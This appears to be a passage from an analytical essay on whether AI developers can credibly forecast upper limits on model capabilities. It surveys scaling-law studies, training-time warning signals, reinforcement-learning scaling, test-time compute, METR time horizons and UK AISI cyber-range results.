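*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyses the benchmark scores of 77 public models from 21 families, whereas most scaling studies follow a single family. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so three combinations of the scores are enough to account for about 97% of the variation between models. The first, a general ability score, accounts for nearly 80% by itself. The second mainly reflects mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming.

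To forecast a new task, Ruan and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to a weighted sum of the three:

Score ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + b)))

*S₁*, *S₂* and *S₃* are a model's ability scores, and the weights *w₁*, *w₂* and *w₃* show how much each matters for the task. The constant *b* shifts the curve. With so many models, some usually fall in the range where task performance begins to rise, so an apparent jump in one family can turn out to be a steep but smooth curve.

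For their main tests, the team fitted the curves to 47 models that had used no more compute than Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter version (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP), and tested them on 30 that had used more. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, both on Wei's list of emergent abilities. For arithmetic, they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of that compute because too many models below the original cutoff already had near-perfect scores. The curves often correctly predicted where scores would start to rise sharply, even when the models used to fit them were only slightly better than guessing. The forecast didn't match the actual trend on IPA Transliterate, which involves converting text to or from phonetic symbols. Ruan and colleagues suggest that none of their benchmarks covered the skills this task needs.

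They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and promised to test them on future models. By 1 September, 20 more models had come out, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, which was trained with about 450 times as much compute as the main cutoff. The curves predicted the new models' scores well on the four main emergent tasks, but were somewhat inaccurate for school mathematics problems when the prompt didn't ask for written reasoning.

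This tested only part of the forecast in advance. The team had already fixed the curve that converts ability scores into a task score, but they worked out each new model's ability scores from its benchmark results after its release. A developer has no such results before training a model. Within one model family, ability scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, so the developer could extrapolate them, but errors in that step would add to the errors in the curve. Ruan and colleagues say that their method doesn't carry over directly to decisions about pre-training.

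Their results for agents are closer to what regulators worry about. They used the results of much weaker models to predict the overall scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, a collection of multi-step tasks. Programming ability was an especially good predictor there and on a second collection, AgentBoard. But they held out only the top 10% of models in these tests, and they predicted averages over many tasks.

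The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Zhang and colleagues, who predict performance on a hard task from easier tasks that tend to improve along with it. It also reports that Ye and colleagues found emergent abilities harder to predict than others, though not entirely unpredictable. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) offers a newer way to estimate a model's missing benchmark scores from those it already has, but recommends Ruan's method for predicting the scores of a model stronger than any in the data.

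All these comparisons would miss an ability that doesn't rise and fall with the benchmarks in the collection. A developer could produce such an ability deliberately. For example, adding a lot of material on computer attacks to the training data might greatly improve the model's hacking ability while its general scores stayed about the same.

### Signals during training

Another approach is to watch a single model as it trains and look for changes inside the network that come before the ability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested such signals on small networks, measuring how far ahead of the ability each signal appeared and how often it appeared in runs where the ability never developed.

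The first part used 466 runs of small networks that learn simple arithmetic or recognise handwritten digits. These networks can show "grokking", where they first memorise their training examples and much later, often quite suddenly, start to get new ones right. On runs left out of the fit, an alarm combining several internal signals went off a median of 10,400 training steps before the change, about 60% of the waiting time. It gave no false alarms in runs that had learned the wrong structure.

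When Howe then applied the alarm to runs with a changed training recipe, most of the warning time disappeared. The alarm had avoided false alarms partly by tracking the overall size of the network's parameters, and the new recipe broke the link between that size and the ability. A simpler signal still worked but was prone to false alarms. Alarms tuned on one kind of task also failed on the other. In the arithmetic runs, no alarm could keep false alarms to 5%, because networks that would never gain the ability showed more apparent progress than those that were about to. Another signal, which had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, failed a test Howe had preregistered; it had mostly been detecting the change in recipe.

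The second part used 118 runs of small language models, most with two layers, to study one ability, called induction. A model with this ability predicts that a repeated sequence of tokens will continue as it did the first time. Earlier research had found that a component that attends to the previous token forms before the ability appears. In 30 runs that differed only in their random seed, this component gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the training needed to reach the ability. The best alarm based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

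Howe then fixed the rule and trained new models. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. The rule gave no false alarms in six comparison runs where the model could not learn induction. But in a language where looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, it gave a false alarm in all ten runs where induction was impossible. Requiring an early sign of the behaviour as well as the component removed those false alarms.

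The gap between the alarm and the ability also depended on the training settings, and halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long. Across 80 runs, the ability arrived at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off, and this revised rule passed another test on five new runs. The alarm therefore goes off after about 84% of the training steps needed to reach the ability. A developer could use it to halt training, but not to support a claim made before training.

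Howe acknowledges that these experiments are too small and simple to show that the method would work for a frontier model, and that most abilities of concern have no known precursor. A company that trains one very large model also has no comparison runs from which to measure false alarms. Blind tests like these are still unusual. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, reports that nearly all the evidence for such early warnings is retrospective. Researchers usually find a signal in a finished model and then look for it in earlier saved versions.

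### When no warning appears

A success rate that climbs from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 is good evidence that an ability is coming, and a developer who sees it has reason not to claim a limit. The absence of such a rise is much weaker evidence that no gain is coming. The error that matters for a claimed limit is missing a real gain, but Howe's study concentrates on false alarms.

In Howe's main group of language models, the ability arrived in 30 runs, and the alarm went off beforehand in every one. An alarm that misses nearly 10% of gains would still have a 5% chance of doing this well. The result also covers only one ability in one kind of model. According to Barez and colleagues, Biderman and colleagues argued that forecasts of which passages a model will memorise should give priority to catching every case, since a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run, whereas a miss means training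 a full model that leaks the passage.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the planned model will gain a dangerous ability, and that a method detects 90% of such gains and never gives a false alarm. If it detects nothing, the chance of a gain falls to about 4%. This is useful, but the full bound claim at the start required a chance below one in a thousand. To bring it that low, the method would have to detect about 99.8% of gains. Testers would need to try it on nearly 1,300 known gains without a miss to be 95% confident that it was that good, and Snell and colleagues tested their method on only four.

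Finding no sign of a coming gain is even weaker evidence when the planned model is much larger than the models examined. For MMLU, Snell's forecast worked with models trained on about 10^22 FLOP but not with less, and the ability appeared at about 5 × 10^22. If a developer had been planning a run of 10^24 FLOP with only smaller models to examine, the method could not have ruled out a gain occurring well before the end of the run. Each of these methods also needs someone to name the ability first, so that there is a task to attempt, a set of examples to train on or a component to watch for.

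## How do later training, tools and longer running time change the forecast?

A forecast built from small pre-trained models covers only the first stage of training. Post-training, tools and longer running time can raise the finished system's scores even if the pre-training run goes exactly as forecast, so a claim about that system has to allow for these gains.

### Measuring gains in units of compute

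If a calculator adds 10 points to a mathematics score and a better prompt adds 10 points to a reading score, it is hard to say which gain is larger. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise a score by as much as the new technique does. The calculation has four steps:

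1. Train a model with compute *C* and measure its score.
2. Add the technique and measure the score again.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

One example is Toolformer, a 2023 model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates, it outscored the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Its compute-equivalent gain on those tests was therefore more than 20. Teaching it to use the tools took about 0.1% as much compute as its pre-training.

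Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5. Asking a model to think step by step had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks. It needed no training, but it made each answer about ten times as expensive. Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results and don't have high confidence in any single figure.

If a technique applied after pre-training improves performance as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would, a developer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP could allow for the gain by reading the forecast at 2 × 10^27 FLOP. This adjustment works only for the task used to measure the gain, because a tool such as a calculator doesn't improve performance on every task. The gain may also change with scale, as it usually does for step-by-step reasoning, and it is unclear how large the combined gain from several techniques would be. Some gains are hard to express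 as extra training compute. For example, Toolformer could use a calendar tool to look up today's date, which no amount of pre-training can supply.

### A scaling law for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much of it for its o3 model as for o1. They wanted a law that would predict its results as reliably as the loss laws predict pre-training, and spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.) The law they settled on is S-shaped:

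R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

*R* is the model's success rate after reinforcement learning with compute *C*, and *R₀* is its success rate at the start. *A* is the ceiling the success rate approaches with unlimited training. *C_mid* is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with *C_mid* at 10,000 GPU-hours and *B* equal to 1. It would reach 28% after 2,500 GPU-hours, 40% after 10,000, 52% after 40,000 and 56% after 90,000.

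Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its success on 1,000 problems they had held back. They fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000, and the results stayed close to the curve. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and continued to 45,000, and the match was again close.

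These forecasts reached two to three times as far as the data, compared with 1,000 times for GPT-4's programming forecast. They also relied on data from the early part of the same run, so nobody could have made them before training. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, although scores on a separate mathematics competition rose along a similar trend.

The ceiling *A* depends on the training recipe as well as on the pre-trained model. In one experiment, calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling. Larger batches of problems had the same effect. A developer who compared recipes in short runs could therefore choose one with a lower ceiling and report that ceiling as the model's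 limit, when someone else could exceed it by using a different recipe.

### From pre-training loss to the score after reinforcement learning

A forecast made before any training has to connect pre-training to later training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this connection in chess, where models can be small and a computer can check every move. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They then taught the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and trained them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They tested 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, using four of the model sizes.

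Models with lower pre-training loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The correlation between the rankings by loss and by puzzles solved rose from 0.93 at the smallest amount of reinforcement learning to 0.99 at the largest. Loss was less predictive of the models' scores just before reinforcement learning began. These results suggest that a developer who can forecast loss well can still use that forecast to predict how models will compare after reinforcement learning, even though that stage could have changed their ranking.

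The S-shaped law was less useful here. Its curve flattens only after very long training, and without runs that go that far, the ceiling can't be estimated reliably. Only the models with 20 million parameters had long enough runs. Shen and colleagues therefore used a straight line for the part of the curve they could see:

R = R_ref + B · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

*R_ref* is the score at a chosen reference amount of reinforcement learning, *C_ref*, and can be predicted from the pre-training loss. *B* is the number of points that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds. *B* was larger for models that had seen more games in pre-training, and slightly larger for bigger models. The combined formula gave good predictions for runs left out of the fit, provided it used the loss the model had actually reached.

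A first test on text showed the same pattern. Shen and colleagues saved a language model with 1 billion parameters at 14 points during its pre-training on mostly mathematical text, then trained each version with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Versions with lower loss scored higher afterwards and improved faster. The test covered only one model size and one subject, and the formula does not predict where the improvement stops.

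### Two curves that fit the same results

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-shaped curve with the straight line on the same training runs. They trained Qwen3-14B, a public model with 14 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and in a second run added some programming problems. They fitted both formulas to the scores up to step 200, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

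Up to step 200, the two formulas were often almost indistinguishable. The table uses the constants that Cheng and colleagues published to calculate each formula's predictions for the mathematics run on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The first two rows are within the range of the data.

| Reinforcement learning (GPU-hours) | S-shaped curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27% | 26% |
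| 3,000 | 32% | 33% |
| 30,000 | 36% | 46% |
| 300,000 | 36% | 59% |

A developer relying on the S-shaped curve could promise that the model would never score above 40% on this test, however long anyone trained it this way. The straight line predicts that the model would pass 40% at about 11,000 GPU-hours. Both formulas explain about 98% of the variation in the scores, so the fit gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

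When training continued, this run followed the straight line more closely. In the run with added programming problems, scores on several tests levelled off, and the straight line increasingly overestimated them. A developer could not have known from the first 200 steps which would happen, even though both runs used the same model and mostly the same problems.

The estimated ceilings were also unstable. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the second run had reached 36.7% by step 200. Its fitted ceiling was 48.5% when Cheng and colleagues measured training in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in steps. The mathematics run's fitted ceiling on the same test was 100%, the highest value the procedure allowed.

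Cheng and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for the close match. In a simplified model of reinforcement learning, they prove that both formulas approximate the same learning process over a short range, with an error that shrinks as the square of the range's width. Both formulas should therefore fit well over a short range, so a good fit there is weak evidence about what happens far beyond it.

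This is a serious problem for an upper limit because the ceiling is the number the developer needs. The cautious choice is the straight line, but it has no ceiling and eventually passes 100%. It can support a limit only if the developer also fixes the amount of reinforcement learning, which the developer can't do if the claim covers any further training by anyone.

Forecasts were even worse for tests unlike the training problems. Training Qwen on mathematics raised its score on CoQA, the reading test, from 12% to 54%, but lowered its score on a tool-use test from 31% to 23%. Training Google's Gemma 3 on the same problems raised its tool-use score from 43% to 53%. A developer who had only the mathematics results could not have predicted these changes, let alone an effect on hacking.

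### Does later training add abilities or draw them out?

One reply is that post-training mostly draws out abilities the model gained in pre-training. If so, a developer might find the limit of later training by studying the pre-trained model closely enough. The best-known evidence comes from Yue and colleagues, who found in 2025 that pre-trained models match or beat their reinforcement-trained versions when both get many attempts at each problem. On this view, reinforcement learning makes the model produce on its first attempt an answer it could already produce occasionally.

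Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. These are the results for Qwen before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics:

| Test | 1 attempt, before | 1 attempt, after | 1,024 attempts, before | 1,024 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73% | 87% | 98% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | 16% | 33% | 90% | 83% |
| AIME 2025 | 12% | 24% | 77% | 83% |
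| CodeContests (programming) | 20% | 26% | 63% | 64% |
| BoxNet (a reasoning task) | 4% | 10% | 34% | 51% |

The first two rows agree with Yue and colleagues. The AIME results are weak evidence either way, because each difference at 1,024 attempts comes from two problems out of 30. BoxNet is harder to reconcile with the reply, since the trained model solved many problems that the original failed in all 1,024 attempts. The original may still have been able to solve them very rarely, because a model that fails 1,024 times could have a success rate of up to about 0.3%.

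The evidence from the answers themselves is also mixed. Cheng and colleagues used another language model to sort answers to 240 questions by strategy. Reinforcement learning reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.2 to 2.7, which is consistent with the reply. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers is a small sample, though. A strategy that the original model used 2% of the time would have a 72% chance of not appearing in it.

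In chess, Shen and colleagues could directly measure the model's probability for each move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes promoted correct moves that had a probability below 5% before, and sometimes strengthened wrong moves instead.

The evidence supports the reply fairly well for short runs of reinforcement learning on problems the model can already sometimes solve. The support is weaker for problems the model almost never solves. Cheng and colleagues also cite a study by Liu and colleagues in which prolonged training widened the range of problems a model could solve.

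Even where the reply is right, it gives the developer only a weak limit. In every row of the table, the original model scores higher with 1,024 attempts than the trained model does with one, so the developer might use the many-attempt score as a ceiling. On AIME 2024, that ceiling would be 90% for a model that started at 16%. On multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses would raise the ceiling to nearly 100%. A user can also give the trained model many attempts, which on BoxNet raised its score above the original model's 34%.

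An ability that a model rarely uses successfully can become far more dangerous if the model starts to succeed more often. A model that breaks into a network once in 1,000 attempts might set off alarms long before it succeeds, but one that succeeds half the time is practical to use in an attack.

The reply also applies mainly to reinforcement learning, because other kinds of post-training bring in information from outside the model. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 40,000 worked solutions from a larger one, the smaller model's AIME 2024 score rose from 14% to 63%, nearly twice what it reached with reinforcement learning on mathematics, though its programming scores fell. A developer would therefore need to consider which stronger models might be available as teachers.

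### More computation for each question

A finished model can also do better if it uses more computation on each question, by writing a longer chain of reasoning, checking its work, or producing many answers and picking the best. In one of Davidson's examples, a second model rated 100 candidate solutions to each mathematics problem and submitted the best. The compute-equivalent gain was more than 26, and each answer took about 200 times as much computation to produce.

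How much the extra computation helps depends heavily on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The non-profit ARC Prize runs the test with two set-ups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

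ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives the model's scores at each setting for how much it reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Each increase in reasoning effort from low upwards raised the model's standard score, but by less each time, a pattern that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes as typical. The model scored nearly 100% once it could keep its own reasoning, whereas extrapolating from the standard results might have put its limit somewhere in the sixties. Its best adapted run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for its best standard run.

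The gap remained in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. In November 2026 it scored 70.3% with the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the model's score as 100%, which it achieved with the adapted set-up. A forecast of 70% would have been about right for the standard set-up but 30 points too low for the adapted one.

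OpenAI had complained about the standard set-up before. Its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% with it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI said that changing two settings raised the model's score above that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored about 30%. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with the software around it. ARC Prize answered that a common set-up makes comparisons fair, and it now reports scores from both set-ups. A common set-up makes sense for comparing models, but to claim an upper limit, a developer needs the highest score that anyone could get with any set-up.

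Forecasters can't list every tool in advance, because models now write their own. When GPT-6 Astra could run code, it built a separate set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols.

Extra computation is also getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell even faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. Earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold a year on AIME 2024 to as much as 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. At 13-fold a year, a budget that pays for 100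 attempts at a task today will pay for 1,300 next year. If a developer rules out a danger because it would take too many attempts, that claim will soon be out of date.

### Better methods discovered later

Training also becomes more efficient. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 2.83 a year between 2012 and 2023. Individual gains can come faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well as Grok 4 with around one-fifth of the training compute.

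A legal limit expressed in compute therefore allows more capable models every year. If the yearly rate of 2.83 continues, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP two years from now will perform like one that would need 8 × 10^25 today. To hold ability constant, a regulator would have to cut the limit to about an eighth of its current level by then. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) adds that a threshold based on pre-training can miss the source of a model's ability altogether if the developer gets its improvements from reasoning.

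The yearly rate is an average, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that the gains depend strongly on scale. Most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes that help more as compute grows: the move to the transformer design that language models now use, and Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and data. A developer who tests a new method on small models may therefore find a modest gain, then a much larger one in the full run.

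Restricting compute would do little to stop researchers from discovering algorithmic improvements. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. Researchers could still have developed half of these improvements under a rule limiting them to eight H100 chips, or to the total compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model.

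Unlike better pre-training methods, better post-training methods can improve a model that already exists. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training improvements are equivalent to tripling training compute each year. If that rate held, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would perform after two years like one trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer who claims a limit for those two years would need to forecast the capabilities of a model trained with the larger amount. The factor of nine is very uncertain, because nearly all the techniques with measured gains date from 2022 and 2023, before reinforcement learning on reasoning became common.

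## Have dangerous capabilities been forecast correctly?

The abilities that worry regulators have mostly arrived sooner than forecasters expected. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) wrote that forecasters might earn some trust through a good track record, but that no such record existed. The target dates of several forecasts have since passed. Most of these forecasts extended a trend across released models or relied on expert opinion, rather than extrapolating from small models that a developer had trained to make the forecast.

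### Why benchmark scores are poor substitutes

Most proposed limits concern breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon, or doing AI research autonomously. Evaluators can't have a model attack a real company or make a real pathogen, so they use proxy tasks, safer exercises meant to require the same skills. According to Barnett and Thiergart, failing a proxy task shows that a model can't do the dangerous task only if a model must be able to do the proxy to do the dangerous task. If the model can get the same result another way, it could fail the proxy and still be dangerous.

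Most hacking benchmarks test one skill at a time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines and can take human experts days or weeks. Scores also depend heavily on the tools around the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of one common type of software flaw in a benchmark. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

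For biological weapons, the danger depends on what a person can do with the model's help. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring this as uplift:

U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it)

The people without the model can still use search engines and other ordinary tools. A value of 1 means the model adds nothing, and 5 means people do five times as well with it. A benchmark that tests the model alone measures neither quantity.

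AI research takes judgement, for instance about which idea is worth months of work, and a program can't mark that. METR's latest tests included some tasks that require such judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although their coding ability kept improving exponentially.

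### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure of autonomy is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model works on it. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people on software and research tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted an S-shaped curve for each model:

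P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

*P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *h* is the time horizon. The constant *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours and succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 1 hour 10 minutes. These figures imply a *β* of about 0.6. On the same curve, the model would complete one in five tasks that take a person 120 hours, although most of METR's tasks were far shorter. A 12-hour horizon is therefore not an upper limit on the length of tasks the model can sometimes complete.

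METR plots the horizons of the strongest models against their release dates to get a trend. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that progress might have sped up in 2024. They put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at around 50 minutes. Doubling every seven months from there gives less than three hours a year later, and doubling every four months gives 6 hours 40 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 6 hours 30 minutes, almost exactly on the faster trend. But Opus 4.6, released the same month, had a horizon nearly twice as long. Even a forecaster who had picked the faster trend could not have known whether a planned model would be close to it, like GPT-5.3-Codex, or far above it, like Opus 4.6.

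The horizons are uncertain because people differ in how long they take to do the same task. METR uses the average time of the people who succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, which is nearly five months of progress if horizons double every four months. A developer can therefore be fairly confident about how fast horizons are growing and still be wrong about whether a model has passed an eight-hour threshold.

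This trend uses release date instead of compute. The date stands in for everything that improved over the period, including compute, data, post-training and tools. A developer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP can use the trend to estimate what the strongest models of next spring might do, but not how the forecast would change with a tenth of the compute.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods of forecasting benchmark scores, using the past results of 38 models. They then used one of these methods to forecast agents' scores in software engineering, hacking and AI research. The method uses a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, which is based on people's choices between two models' answers, and then uses the rating to predict the benchmark score.

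Pimpale and colleagues predicted that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, and that agents with little elicitation would solve 54%. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast for the best agents was about six points too high. The same model solved about 74% with mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal set-up, so the forecast for agents with little elicitation was about 20 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had expected the extra elicitation to add 33 points, but it added about seven. They had warned that their forecast might be too conservative because it left out recent gains from longer reasoning.

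### When the pace of progress changes

Trends like these can fail if the rate of progress changes, and METR found evidence of such a change at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there in 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the figures behind this estimate. On an index that combines many benchmark scores, Anthropic's models have gained 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

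A forecast that extended the earlier rate from October 2025 would have predicted only about half of the following year's gain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, so a forecast based on compute would have missed it too. METR tentatively estimates that AI's own contribution to the research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The public also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). A forecaster outside the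 company would have had even less evidence.

Specialists had not expected this much acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected the acceleration to be substantial, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Tom Davidson, who led the survey of compute-equivalent gains, wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised, and was improving faster.

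The new rate may be no safer to extrapolate than the old one. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that each improvement takes more work to find than the last, so AI has to help researchers more and more just to sustain the faster rate. Progress will speed up again if that help grows quickly enough and slow down if it stops growing.

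An error in the estimated rate of post-training improvement compounds over the period a claim covers. If improvements came twice as fast as in Anthropic's informal estimate, the allowance for a two-year claim would rise from 9 to 81 times the compute.

### Hacking

The nearest thing to an advance forecast of hacking ability comes from AISI, which estimates models' time horizons on its own set of exercises in finding and exploiting security flaws. A model's time horizon here is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, with 2.5 million tokens allowed per attempt. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

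By a rough calculation, Mythos Preview far exceeded AISI's fitted trend. AISI put the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Doubling every 4.7 months from there gives about 40 minutes by April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview solved all six exercises that AISI rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. The longest exercise was only 12 hours, so AISI couldn't tell where the model's reliability would start to fall. AISI had cautioned that its fitted curve was not a prediction. Dropping any single model from the fit kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but that stability did not indicate that a jump was coming.

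Short exercises didn't reveal it either. Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, which UC Today described as broadly comparable to other leading models. The difference showed up in The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and The Decoder reports that a later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10. The attack succeeds only if every step works, so a small improvement per step can produce a gain this large. If the steps were independent, raising the success rate of each from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the overall rate from 30% to 60%.

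AISI then built a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results from December:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
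| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

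Some conditions of the test favoured the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Switching off the safeguards is right for measuring capability, because safeguards limit what a model is allowed to do. The lack of defenders matters more, because a company that watches its network might notice an intruder within 15 hours. But if OpenAI had claimed before training GPT-6 Astra that the model could not break into a hardened company network unaided, and had cited GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in support, this test would have been strong evidence against the claim.

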